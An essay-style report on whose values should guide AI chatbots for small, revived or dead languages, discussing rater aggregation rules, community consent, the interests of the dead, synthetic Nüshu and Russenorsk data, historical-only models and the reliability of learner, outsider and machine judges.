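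For some dormant languages, outside scholars may read the old records better than anyone in the heritage community, at least when a revival begins. The linguist David Crystal, whom Davis quotes, thinks that a community should make its own decisions about its language and that outsiders can help inform those decisions. But Davis observes that scholars guided by scientific curiosity give priority to languages with unusual features over languages whose communities feel strongly about them. A linguist might want the ceremonial text translated because it contains a rare verb form, but being able to read the text doesn't give the linguist permission to share it.

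Hobbyists and other outside users may well outnumber everyone else who chats with a model in the language. Baum describes a common intuition that it is fair for people to have a say in decisions that affect them, which supports counting these users' values. But a bad answer usually does them little harm, and they may not recognise it as bad. In *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*, Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) imagine a Romanian boy who asks a chatbot for male role models and gets the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, on the grounds that he played a significant part in Romanian history. A rater who knew little about Romania might find that answer informative.

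Some people belong to several of these groups. A new speaker may also be a descendant and sit on the language board, so a developer who sorts raters into groups is deciding which group each person's views represent.

### Fair principles and negotiated norms

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about values. Even someone who found the true moral theory probably couldn't persuade everyone else of it, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people could accept as fair despite disagreeing about values, and considers three ways to find them.

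One approach is to look for principles that people already share, perhaps for different reasons. Elders, learners and hobbyists would probably all agree that a model shouldn't invent a word and present it as ancient, but they would not all agree about how it should handle ceremonial text.

Gabriel's second approach is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. If they might be either the elder or the hobbyist, declining to translate seems better, because the hobbyist would lose only an evening's reading, whereas the elder would see a lifelong restriction permanently broken. But they might also be the descendant with no teacher, for whom the translation is the only way to recover the ceremony. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil would lean towards helping whoever is worst off, and it isn't obvious whether that is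 the elder or the descendant.

His third approach is voting and public discussion. A vote can make a decision legitimate because people have actually endorsed it, but somebody still has to decide who votes. *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), which Gabriel later wrote with Geoff Keeling, argues that AI should be aligned with whatever principles fair processes produce. For a small language, much of the argument would then be about which process is fair.

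Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target. In their view, a rater's choice is evidence about values and norms. When developers ask which of two answers is less harmful, raters apply a standard of harm, and their choice may have little to do with what they would enjoy as users. In one of their examples, most users say they would like a model that can generate copyrighted stories. That doesn't settle whether the model should generate them, and copyright holders might reasonably have a veto.

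The same difficulty arises when people choose between a translation of the ceremonial text and a refusal. A hobbyist who picks the translation is probably judging which reply is more useful to them, while an elder who picks the refusal is judging whether the text may be told. Adding up their votes combines answers to two different questions. The developer could ask everyone whether the text may be told, but most hobbyists would have to guess.

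Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by each kind of system negotiate its norms. This may be more practical for small communities, because agreeing that a model shouldn't translate the texts on a certain list is easier than rating thousands of pairs of answers. If people can't agree, a developer could follow the norms they would hypothetically agree to. That seems risky here, since the person imagining the agreement would probably be an outsider.

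*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) also favours fair agreement, and proposes ways to approximate it when time or information is short. Speakers of a very small language may be able to reach an actual agreement, since a group of thirty Livonian speakers, for example, could meet in one room.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) raises a different worry, that a fair procedure may endorse bad values if the people negotiating hold them. It argues for fixed minimum standards that no system may violate, with plenty of room for variety beyond them. Small communities can have objectionable norms like anyone else. Crystal mentions the belief that women cannot be allowed to teach men, and a language tutor that enforced it would be hard to defend. But declining to translate a ceremony would not come close to violating any plausible minimum standard.

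Someone has to set the minimum standards, however, and the usual candidates are outsiders. Gabriel proposes human rights as a starting point because many traditions support them. He also cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics. Private industry produced the largest share of them, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

### Forty raters and a ceremonial text

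Imagine that a developer asks forty people whether the model should translate the ceremonial text or decline. The numbers are invented.

| Raters | Number | Prefer declining | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elders | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Descendants who are learning the language | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Hobbyists | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| All | 40 | 17 | 42.5% |

If each person has one vote, translating beats declining by 23 to 17, so the model translates the text. Standard preference training gives much the same result, because a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes would score the translation about 0.30 higher than the refusal.

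Suppose everyone's views stay the same but each group has equal weight instead. The developer averages 100, 75 and 20 per cent and gets 65 per cent for declining, so the model declines. Each elder's vote then counts for more than eight times as much as each hobbyist's. The model also declines if the elders have a veto.

More data would make each percentage more precise, but it wouldn't settle which of the two counting rules is right. With ten times as many raters and the same shares, the totals would still be 42.5 and 65 per cent. In practice, the developer could only find more learners and hobbyists, because there are only three elders.

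Giving each participant one vote is less neutral than it looks, because the result depends heavily on who is recruited. If only ten hobbyists had taken part and two of them had preferred declining, the total would have been 14 of 25, or 56 per cent, and the model would have declined. An advertisement on a popular language-learning forum could therefore bring in enough hobbyists to change the result.

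Baum's other paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers how people could deliberately change such totals, and mentions fertility policy and genocide as extreme examples. Many small languages are small because of past violence or suppression, so counting each person equally gives their communities less influence because of that history.

Giving each group equal weight has a similar weakness. Suppose the developer sorts the 25 hobbyists into three clubs of ten, ten and five, with two, two and one in favour of declining. In each club, 20 per cent are in favour, the same as among the hobbyists as a whole. But there are now five groups, so the average falls to 47 per cent and the model translates. Baum compares this kind of problem to gerrymandering, where officials change who wins by how they draw electoral districts.

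Giving each person one vote treats people as equals and doesn't require a developer to judge whose opinion is worth more. But Baum warns that it can let a majority tyrannise everyone else, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises a similar concern about pooled ratings. Zhao and colleagues say that treating all members of a community as interchangeable creates a "veneer of equality", because they don't all have the same knowledge. For instance, most of their participants found a test example about pineapple picking offensive, while some saw no bias in it. Zhao and colleagues recommend giving people more responsibility as they earn trust, and having raters explain their disagreements to one another. They also say the work shouldn't fall disproportionately on marginalised members. If there are only three elders, they could easily end up doing more than their share.

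A developer might try to avoid choosing between groups by weighting each person's views by how strongly they hold them, so that a few people with intense objections could outweigh many with a mild interest. But Baum points out that some people hold sacred values, which they refuse to trade against anything else. If an elder's objection is treated as infinitely strong, it outweighs the preferences of any number of hobbyists, but capping its strength would misrepresent what the elder believes.

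Another rule gives every side something. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, draws on the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for using randomness in algorithmic decisions. If the group average measured the strength of the claims, the model would decline in 65 conversations out of 100 and translate the text in the other 35. This might work well for wedding blessings, where some couples would get a blessing that mentions a saint and others a secular one. It makes little sense for a restricted text, because a single translation would release it.

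*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) concludes that choosing a rule for combining people's judgements is itself a moral decision. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) argues that crowdsourcing, human feedback and written constitutions all fail to make a model's answers legitimate when people reasonably disagree.

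The developer still has to decide how to handle the request, and for this text, giving the elders a veto, or at least extra weight, seems easier to defend than giving them one vote each. They know the restriction best, they would lose most if the model broke it, and nobody could undo the disclosure. The nine learners who agree with them strengthen the case, though the three who disagree are the best reason to hesitate. These reasons don't apply to a question such as which of two grammar explanations is clearer, where the hobbyists' votes are as good as anyone's because they are learning too.

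### A community split over going online

Some people may not want their language in an AI system at all. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) reports on this argument in Mexico. It notes that UNESCO planned a discussion of AI and living heritage around five questions that arose from existing applications. The Lab thinks the question of whether to build one deserves equal attention. The Ayuujk linguist Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil says that communities should decide whether they need AI. She also writes that if digital technology were a shared good with fair access, nobody would dispute including Indigenous languages in it. Her objection is therefore mainly to who owns the technology and profits from it.

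In May 2026, fifteen digital activists who speak Tsotsil, Tseltal and Ch'ol met in Chiapas to discuss whether and how they wanted to engage with AI. These languages have many speakers, so we can only infer that the same disputes would arise in a community with a handful. The activists are also unlikely to be typical of their communities, since they are already online.

Preference data are nearly useless for settling such a split, because they can't record the view that neither answer should exist. People who hold that view probably won't sign up as raters, so the forty raters may include nobody who thinks the language should stay offline, however common that opinion is in the community. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that educators opposed to AI may likewise have stayed away from their workshops.

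One willing speaker with a box of recordings can put a language online, so keeping it offline requires almost everyone to cooperate. The usual argument for caution is that a community can agree later but may find it very hard to withdraw consent once a developer has trained a model on its texts. The argument against waiting is that elders die, which is a strong reason to record them now but a much weaker reason to train a chatbot, because a family or an archive can keep the recordings private.

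A chatbot that only members can use might be a compromise between those who want one and those who don't. It wouldn't address some objections, such as Aguilar Gil's question of whether AI is worth the water, energy and minerals it consumes. It also wouldn't help much if a public model has already learned the language from old printed books.

Consulting the community isn't enough if its answer has no effect. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), a paper about Hakka, a Chinese language with millions of speakers, warns that participation may remain merely consultative when people have no enforceable right to decide. If a developer would go ahead whatever people said, the fact that they took part doesn't show that they agreed. How a community could enforce a refusal is partly a legal question.

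### A language that two groups claim

Suppose a government once moved a people to two distant places. One group now has 900 members and wants to teach an old ceremony in its schools with help from a chatbot. The other has 60 members, who still perform the ceremony and want to keep it private. Both groups descend from the language's speakers, and each considers itself the language's proper guardian.

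If the developer counts the two groups as one people and each person follows their group's position, the larger group wins with 94 per cent. Counting them as two peoples with equal weight produces a tie. The groups may disagree about whether they are one people or two, and a vote can't settle that because the developer would first have to choose how to count it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when people can't agree, each side can run its own AI system, as long as neither system does much harm to others. That would work for much of what a chatbot does, since the two groups could have different wedding blessings, greetings and preferred words without interfering with each other. A shared model could also let users choose which group's usage they get, or show where each version comes from. The participants in Hawai'i wanted a tool that named a source's author and that author's teachers,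 so that readers could judge whose interpretation they were getting.

Separate systems would not protect the ceremony, because anyone could read the larger group's translation. A veto would protect it, but it would let 60 people decide what 900 others may teach their children about their own ancestors. If any group that claims the language gets a veto, somebody has to judge which claims are genuine, and both groups may have good reason not to trust an outside developer to do that.

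## Languages with no speakers left, and the values of the dead

A developer can ask a language's elders, learners and descendants what a model should do, though their answers may differ. But no one alive grew up speaking Hittite, so no one can say from experience that an answer sounds rude, and scholars can correct the grammar only by comparing it with surviving texts. Researchers have still used language models to write new sentences in scripts and languages that families no longer pass on. They could partly test whether the sentences were well formed, but had almost no way to test whether they reflected anyone's values.

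### New sentences in a women's script

Nüshu is a script that women in Jiangyong County in southern China used to write the local Chinese dialect when few girls had access to schooling. Each character stands for a syllable. *NüshuRescue* (Yang, Ma and Vosoughi, 2024) says that the last native speaker of Nüshu died in 2004, presumably meaning the last woman who had learned the script in the traditional way. People still study it. *Lines linking lives* (Hou, 2025) says that Hu Xin, the script's youngest designated inheritor, began evening classes in 2000 with her mother and sisters.

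In an early experiment, Yang, Ma and Vosoughi gave a Nüshu–Chinese dictionary and 35 example sentences to GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model that couldn't read Nüshu, and asked it to convert Chinese sentences into Nüshu. On 50 sentences they had held back, it scored 48.69 per cent on a strict character-by-character match. This is almost certainly a share of characters, because a share of whole sentences would be a multiple of 2 per cent. A simple program rejected any output that differed in length from the Chinese original, and without that check the score fell to 31.37 per cent.

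"Accuracy" here means choosing the same Nüshu character for each Chinese one as the project's annotators, who used a book of Nüshu calligraphy with expert-checked translations. This is hard because one Nüshu character can stand for as many as 35 Chinese characters. But the Chinese original determined what each sentence said, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a woman in Jiangyong would have said it.

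The researchers then had the model convert 180 sentences from a modern Chinese dataset and corrected small errors by hand, which produced 98 new Nüshu sentences. One of these states the size of a population but lacks the figures, because the researchers had removed all numerals. Adding 87 of the new sentences to 400 older ones in the training data of a small Nüshu-to-Chinese translation program raised its word-overlap score from 0.07 to 0.14 out of 1. The new sentences add nothing to the record of what women wrote in Nüshu, though, and they make up about a sixth of the enlarged collection. If somebody later trains a chatbot on all 598 sentences without separating the two kinds, it will learn modern Chinese prose as if it were women's writing from Jiangyong.

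Filling a gap in a damaged text is easier to test than composing a new sentence, which has no original to compare it with. *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models* (2026), a study of Latin manuscripts, describes how models restore clay tablets by treating each missing sign as a blank to fill. Researchers can hide a sign that is still legible and see whether the model recovers it.

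Even the 500 older Nüshu sentences are weak evidence of the women's values. The book they come from is mostly traditional Chinese poems and literature, though it also has diary entries and a speech that someone wrote after her mother scolded her. One sentence in the collection is a Confucian saying that a noble man brings out the good in others. A model trained on this material would learn a good deal of classical Chinese morality from text in a women's script.

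A newer project, *NüshuVoice* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), joined 873 recordings of single syllables into 1,252 sentences and trained a program on them to read Nüshu aloud. Listeners rated the program's speech 4.97 out of 5 for intelligibility and found it about as natural as the joined recordings (3.31 against 3.34). But nobody had spoken the joined sentences as a whole, so they lack the rhythm and pauses of real speech. The team recommends labelling synthetic speech clearly so that people don't mistake it for historical recordings. The same precaution seems sensible for synthetic sentences.

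### Rebuilding a traders' pidgin

Russenorsk was a pidgin, a simplified language that Russians and Norwegians used for trade. Nobody learns a pidgin as a first language, so Russenorsk never had native speakers. In *Smotrom tvoja på ander drogoj verden! Resurrecting Dead Pidgin with Generative Models*, Tikhonov, Bykova and colleagues (2025) compiled a 691-entry dictionary of Russenorsk and gave it to two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They asked the models for hypotheses about where the words came from, how their sounds had changed and how the grammar worked.

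The researchers compared the answers with 27 features that scholars had already described. Claude proposed 21 of them and o1 proposed 17, and together they covered 22. The models might have learned these features in training, so the researchers also asked about Russenorsk with an empty dictionary, and the models proposed only two. When asked about a pidgin that doesn't exist, the models guessed five, presumably from what they had learned about pidgins in general. The models therefore seem to have derived most of the features from the dictionary.

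This is a better check than the Nüshu experiment had, but the scholars and the models relied on much the same surviving texts. If those texts are unrepresentative, both will make the same mistake. For example, every recorded greeting in Russenorsk contains a Russian element. That may be true of the language itself, or it may only be because most of the recorded texts are Norwegian in origin.

The team also had Claude translate 35 sentences into Russenorsk and measured how closely the letters matched the historical versions. Translations from Russian scored 67.7 out of 100 when the model had the dictionary, grammatical rules and example sentences, but only 29.2 without the examples. An untranslated Norwegian sentence scores about 17. Much of the apparent success was therefore copying. Tikhonov and colleagues concede that their method is "not strictly falsifiable" and call for evaluation by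 experts in Scandinavian contact languages. They also had the model retell a Russian folk tale in which a magic tree grants an old couple's wishes until they ask for too much, then turns them into bears. The lesson about greed comes from the original tale, so the retelling is not evidence of what Russenorsk's users thought about it.

### Which Romans, and which Christians

Latin has no native speakers either, but it has many competent readers and a large literature, so experts can catch a Latin chatbot's mistakes. In 2023, the blog Robophilosophy reported that the developer of @ve, a chatbot for Latin learners built on OpenAI's GPT-3, had a specialist test it and warned that it repeatedly made errors, sometimes in word order and possibly in meaning.

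Expertise in Latin doesn't settle what the chatbot should value. Suppose a student asks it, in Latin, whether it is good to want fame. Cicero and Augustine both wrote excellent Latin, but they disagreed about this. Cicero told a Roman court that everyone is drawn to praise, and the best people most of all to glory. Nearly five centuries later, Augustine called the love of praise a vice, though one that had kept some Romans from worse vices. A model that averages their views might produce the answer that fame is fine in moderation, which neither man believed.

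Counting texts wouldn't be a neutral way to choose. Most surviving Latin dates from after the fall of the western Roman Empire, and many of its writers were clergy, so Augustine's side would probably have more texts. A developer could instead choose the period that most students read, but that would follow modern teachers' preferences.

It seems better for the chatbot to say whose view it is giving. There is some evidence that naming a speaker also improves the answer. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 866 questions to test how well models can write as people in particular English-speaking settings between 1831 and 1930. One question asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. A British colonial commission credited Macaulay in 1882, but an Indian nationalist historian wrote in 1922 that Indians had led the way before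 Macaulay's memorandum. GPT-5.4's score for writing such passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when the researchers gave it the questions with the wrong speakers.

The same probably holds for Latin, where the differences between periods are much larger. Cuscito, Ferrara and Ruskov (2025), in *The Latin Language Evolved Over Time, Masked Models Disregard That*, report that developers rarely account for major historical changes when training Latin models, and that the models perform worse as a result. Naming the speaker still leaves open how patient or stern the chatbot should be with the student, and which requests it should refuse. Living teachers and students are the obvious people to ask, since they will use the chatbot.

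### Whether the dead have claims

That conclusion assumes that the dead have no claims on us. Some philosophers think they do, even though the dead can't feel or know anything. Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) and George Pitcher's *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) are two well-known defences of this view. For example, by many accounts, families in Jiangyong burned or buried women's Nüshu writings with them. A woman might have asked her daughter to burn her letters, but the daughter kept them, and a century later a developer wants to train a chatbot on them.

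The argument assumes that people can be harmed by things they never find out about. If the woman's neighbours had read her letters aloud for amusement while she was alive, they would have harmed her even if she never knew. On Feinberg's account, an interest is a stake in what actually happens, so a breach of someone's privacy defeats their interest in it whether or not they feel disappointed.

The next premise is that some interests concern events after death. People care about what will actually happen to their children, reputation and private papers, not just about dying with the belief that all will be well.

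The most disputed premise is that somebody is harmed when such an interest fails after its owner has died. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because when it comes we no longer exist, and the same reasoning seems to rule out harm after death. Pitcher replies that the victim is the living person, not the corpse. He says that if the world were destroyed under Ronald Reagan's successor, it would be true during Reagan's own term that Reagan was the second-to-last president. The later event wouldn't alter the past, but it would make something true of Reagan. Likewise, the developer would make it true that the woman, while she lived, had an interest that was going to fail. Feinberg adopts this account.

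If we also assume that harming someone's interests is a reason not to do something, the developer has a reason to leave the letters alone. Other considerations could still outweigh that reason, perhaps including descendants' wish to learn the script.

Ernest Partridge, in *Posthumous Interests and Posthumous Respect* (1981), denies that people's interests survive them. He thinks we should respect the wishes of the dead anyway, because the practice benefits living people by giving them confidence that others will respect their wishes too. Joan Callahan, in *On Harming the Dead* (1987), argues that we can explain our moral convictions about the dead without supposing that anyone harms them. For instance, living people may have interests at stake, or we may think that what the dead person wanted was worthwhile.

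The disagreement may not matter much for the letters, since Partridge's practice would protect them too. It matters more when the wish seems bad. Suppose a medieval monk would have wanted every Latin text used to condemn heretics. On Feinberg and Pitcher's view, he might have a claim, although the interests of living people would easily outweigh it. If his wish matters only if we think it worthwhile, he has no claim at all.

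Even if Feinberg and Pitcher are right, their argument gives a developer limited guidance, because it protects only interests that people actually had. It is a reason not to expose papers that somebody wanted destroyed. It may also be a reason not to present invented sentences as a real person's words, since most people care how others represent them. But the dead never considered many of the questions a developer faces. Hittite scribes, for example, had no view on how a chatbot should address strangers. The developer would have to guess what they would have endorsed, and the main evidence is the surviving text.

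### What survives, and who wrote it down

Surviving text can mislead because it may differ systematically from the text that was lost, a problem known as survivorship bias. Suppose 100 women wrote letters about their marriages, 60 complaining and 40 approving. If families kept a tenth of the complaints and half of the approving letters, 6 complaints and 20 approving letters would remain. A model trained on them would learn that 77 per cent of the women approved, when the true figure was 40 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers for Nüshu. According to MultiLingual's *The Revival of Nüshu*, authentic work was often not preserved, so even the number of characters is uncertain.

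Researchers can add to the loss without meaning to. Yang, Yi and colleagues discarded any Nüshu sentence in which a character differed from its modern digital form by even one stroke. This made their data more reliable, but it also removed sentences by writers with unusual handwriting or habits.

In other cases, outsiders did the writing. The Mediterranean Lingua Franca was a contact language that people around North Africa and the Levant spoke but rarely wrote. In *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?*, Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026) report finding passages of it in the published journal of a French captain who commanded Algerian troops in Senegal in 1861. In one, a speaker tells someone that he is as brave as a gazelle and talks like a parrot. A model trained on the journal might learn how soldiers talked in front of their captain, or only how he thought they talked,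 but it would learn very little about what they valued when he wasn't there.

A text can also record values that its writer didn't endorse. According to an article from the Geneva Graduate Institute, Nüshu works are mainly poems, on subjects that include needlework, religion, personal feelings and social norms, and some scholars read the script as resistance to patriarchy. A poem about a wife's duties could be sincere advice, a convention of the form or a complaint that its readers would have recognised. A chatbot trained on the poems might defend such duties or object to them, depending on which interpretation its developer rewarded.

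*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* separates claims about texts, discourse and populations. It argues that models trained on historical writing capture the structure of surviving archives, not past minds. In the case of the imaginary marriage letters, a researcher could safely say that most of the surviving ones approve of marriage. It would take more evidence to say that approval was the normal way to write about marriage in Nüshu, and far more to say that most women in Jiangyong approved of their marriages.

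### Models trained only on old text

The most ambitious way to recover past values is to train a model only on text from the period. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a model trained on English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one whose training text stops at 1913. Similar models exist for Polish from before 1918 (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026) and for Classical Chinese (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026). This approach would be impossible for a language with little surviving text. The 1913 model was trained on about 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas the Nüshu collection began with 500 sentences.

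Nobody from 1913 can supply the sample answers or preference data that would turn such a model into a chatbot. Luo and colleagues point out that feedback from modern people or models brings modern assumptions with it. They therefore built each sample answer from the words of a single passage written before 1913, plus only a short list of extra words such as "the" and "this". Some sample dialogues came from catechisms, and others from British parliamentary debates.

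But a modern model still ranked the candidate answers by quality, and the researchers kept the highest-ranked ones. So the judgement of what makes a good answer was at least partly modern, even though the words were old.

Later facts can also slip into the training text. The 1913 model gave an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently because a library had catalogued a long-running periodical under the year it began. Leaked values are harder to spot than leaked facts, since a date can be plainly wrong for 1913, but somebody at the time might have held a slightly more modern attitude to divorce. Almost 98 per cent of the training text came from Harvard Library's collections, and Luo and colleagues say the model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview".

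So far, these models predict old writing better than they produce it. In Underwood and colleagues' test, Talkie did best of the openly available models when they were scored on the probability they assigned to genuine historical answers. When the models wrote their own passages, Talkie's chat version scored 32.9 and the best modern model, GPT-5.6, scored 71.7, on a scale where genuine answers average about 90. The strongest modern models imitate the style of a decade very well, but they exaggerate whatever differs from present-day norms, and can make nineteenth-century women implausibly pious, for example. Claude models judged the passages, and the researchers checked the rankings against those of six people. Underwood and colleagues also acknowledge that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites.

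We could still learn something about past norms from a good enough historical model. Underwood and colleagues suggest choosing a piece of advice from a 1910 book on manners and measuring how the probability a model assigns to it varies by year, country and kind of writing. Advice that is likely in etiquette books but unlikely in novels may have been a rule that people often broke. The researchers say that no model they tested is reliable enough for this yet.

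People may believe such a model long before it is reliable. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people in Britain and the United States talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgements, for example on a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support her. Before and after, participants rated how much people a century ago had valued being kind, honest and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to Talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5.

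Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed, because the model extrapolates from what was written and preserved. Their participants nonetheless changed their minds about a generation after a session that typically lasted 22 minutes. They were judging English speakers of the past, and could read thousands of other books about them. Someone who talks to a chatbot posing as an ancestor, in a language with few surviving texts, would have much less to check it against.

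## What learners, outsiders and machine judges get right and wrong

Hundreds of people could judge a Cornish wedding blessing, but very few of them are native speakers. A developer who wants the blessing rated will probably have to rely on learners, outsiders who read it in translation, or another language model.

Most research on non-native speakers and machines as judges uses questions with a correct answer, such as whether a film review is favourable. In preference training, judges choose the better of two answers, and there is much less evidence about how well these judges do that.

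### Learners with dictionaries

In *Rethinking Annotation*, Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2022) recruited 36 learners of English, Korean or Indonesian, split equally among basic, intermediate and advanced levels. Half of the learners decided whether film or hotel reviews were positive or negative, and found the words in a passage that answered a question. The others marked names, such as those of people and places, and decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Some learners could use a dictionary, while others had only a Google translation beside the text. The learners completed each task's 120 items in batches of ten over six days. Three native speakers of each language did the same work.

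On average, learners got 7.48 items in ten right and native speakers got 8.53. Ten items took the learners about 6.7 minutes and the native speakers 4.1. "Right" here means matching the labels in existing datasets, with partial credit for marking names and finding answers. The scores out of ten varied by task and by level:

| Task | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
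| Positive or negative review | 6.96 | 8.26 | 8.43 | 9.00 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 6.96 | 6.38 | 6.64 | 7.59 |
| Marking names | 7.98 | 8.48 | 7.75 | 8.99 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 6.56 | 7.88 | 7.71 | 8.51 |

Beginners were clearly weaker at reviews and passages, but advanced learners did no better overall than intermediate ones. Each learner score comes from only six people, so small differences between levels may reflect who took part. The second task was hard even for native speakers, partly because some items were ambiguous. In one item, the first sentence described people standing at a street corner in France, the second said that some people were touring a factory, and raters couldn't tell whether these were the same people.

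The type of help also mattered. Learners of Indonesian scored 8.14 with a dictionary and 7.05 with machine translation. Learners of Korean also did better with a dictionary, but learners of English did better with translation. Yoo and colleagues recommend translations for languages that machines translate reliably, and dictionaries for the rest. This is fairly good news for revived languages. They usually have a dictionary, because the people who revived them needed one, while good machine translation requires far more text.

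Combining several people's labels also helped. When Yoo and colleagues gave each item the label that most learners had chosen, about 21.5 labels in 120 were wrong, compared with about 19 for native speakers. Voting works because people make different mistakes. If three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 75 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority answer will be right about 84 per cent of the time.

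The near-tie held in English and Korean, but learners did clearly worse than native speakers in Indonesian, which Yoo and colleagues class as the language with the fewest resources. Averaged over the four tasks, the learners' votes were wrong on 21.5 items in each language. The native speakers often disagreed with the datasets in English and Korean, where their votes were wrong on about 23 and 22 items, but they were wrong on only 14 in Indonesian. With only three native speakers per language, some of this could be chance.

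Voting among learners can't remove a mistake they all make. One Korean reviewer wrote that a film's story was difficult and that the film was worth watching, with no full stop between the two statements. Learners labelled the review negative, but native speakers labelled it positive. An Indonesian question contained a phrase that literally means "teachings believed by" and is better translated as "religion". The learners missed the answer, which all the native speakers found. Learners of a revived language may be especially likely to share mistakes, because many of them will have used the same few textbooks.

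Yoo and colleagues also tested whether learners' labels were good enough to train a model. They had too few real labels, so they took 10,000 items from existing datasets and gave them artificial labels that followed the pattern of the learners' answers. Models trained on these reached about 94 per cent of the performance of models trained on the original labels. They also did much better than models trained on data translated from another language, scoring 89.1 compared with 79.3 on English reviews, for example.

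This simulation probably makes learners look better than they are. It reproduces how often learners chose the wrong label for each kind of item, but not which phrases misled them. A model can often average out errors that are scattered at random. But if real learners all misread the same idiom, a model trained on their labels would learn the same mistake.

Yoo and colleagues argue that their approach would suit endangered languages such as Irish, which by their figures has about 73,000 native speakers who use it daily and more than a million learners. They also mention Jejueo, from South Korea, whose fluent speakers are elderly and harder for researchers to reach than younger people who speak it less well. They tested neither language. Learners of Irish can get corrections from tens of thousands of people, far more than the thirty or so available to learners of Livonian. Yoo and colleagues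 acknowledge that it may be hard to recruit learners for a language that few people study.

Labelling texts seemed to be useful practice. Beginners' scores on a ten-word vocabulary test rose from 7.3 to 8.4 within a session, although the words came from the texts they had just labelled. A Cornish evening class might therefore benefit from rating a chatbot's answers.

But none of the four tasks asked learners which of two answers they preferred. A learner who can tell that a hotel review is favourable may not notice that a blessing sounds stiff. Whether learners' preferences should count at all is a separate question.

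### People who read a translation

In *Named Entity Recognition with Partially Annotated Training Data* (2019), annotators who didn't know Bengali marked names in Bengali text. They could do this because foreign names look different from the Bengali words around them. They were usually right when they marked something as a name, but they missed many names, partly because they were deliberately working fast.

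*Building Low-Resource NER Models Using Non-Speaker Annotation* (2020) compared non-speakers with fluent speakers at labelling names in Indonesian, Russian and Hindi text. Models trained on the non-speakers' labels did as well as or better than models transferred from a language with more data. Outsiders' labels can therefore be useful for a task this simple when no speaker is available.

An outsider could do similar work on the Cornish blessing, such as checking that it includes the couple's names. But they couldn't tell from an English translation which word for "you" the chatbot had chosen.

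Translation can also distort judgements of tone. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how language models respond when a user gets a fact wrong, and labels the phrases that affirm the user or push back. For languages other than English, a lead annotator labelled answers that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had translated into English. Two native speakers of each language then checked the labels against the original answers and sometimes changed the labels. In a few cases, the English ideas of affirming and pushing back didn't fit the other language neatly.

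The native speakers were members of the research team or people they knew, and they started from the lead annotator's labels, which may have made them less likely to disagree. They still changed some labels, which suggests that a person who rates a translated answer is partly rating how polite the translation program made it sound.

Developers with enough money and enough speakers can test their raters' language skills before relying on them. *MENLO* (2025), a project on how native-like models' answers are in 47 languages, used three raters per language from an outside company, all of whom had to pass a fluency test. For 43 of the languages, the project also hired an expert after a half-hour language interview. For Livonian, three raters would be about a tenth of everyone who can communicate in the language, and someone would still have to test them.

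### Machine judges

Machine judges often agree with human raters when evaluating English text. In one early test, leading models did so more than 80 per cent of the time. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys whether researchers have checked that this holds in other languages. It covers a large archive of language-technology research up to November 2025. Of the 650 papers there that mentioned machine judges, only 33 used one to evaluate text in a multilingual or low-resource setting.

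Of those 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human ratings or known correct answers in at least one language, often English. One team built a judge of conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, then checked it only against ratings of English conversations. Eight papers reported no check, and three of those used judges on text in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. None of the 33 papers covered an Indigenous language of the Americas or the Pacific Islands. The search relied on titles and abstracts in English, so it may have missed relevant work.

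Researchers who tested machine judges in smaller languages mostly got discouraging results. In one experiment that the survey describes, five judges were inconsistent across 25 languages. Their average Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.3, and it was lower still in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly solved the problem. Another study found that judges agreed with people less in Bengali and Odia, and on answers that depended on cultural details.

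*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) notes that judges' decisions can also depend on which answer comes first. A developer who knows no Cornish can test for this by showing the judge the same two blessings in both orders. If the verdict changes, it is unreliable, but a verdict that stays the same could still be wrong.

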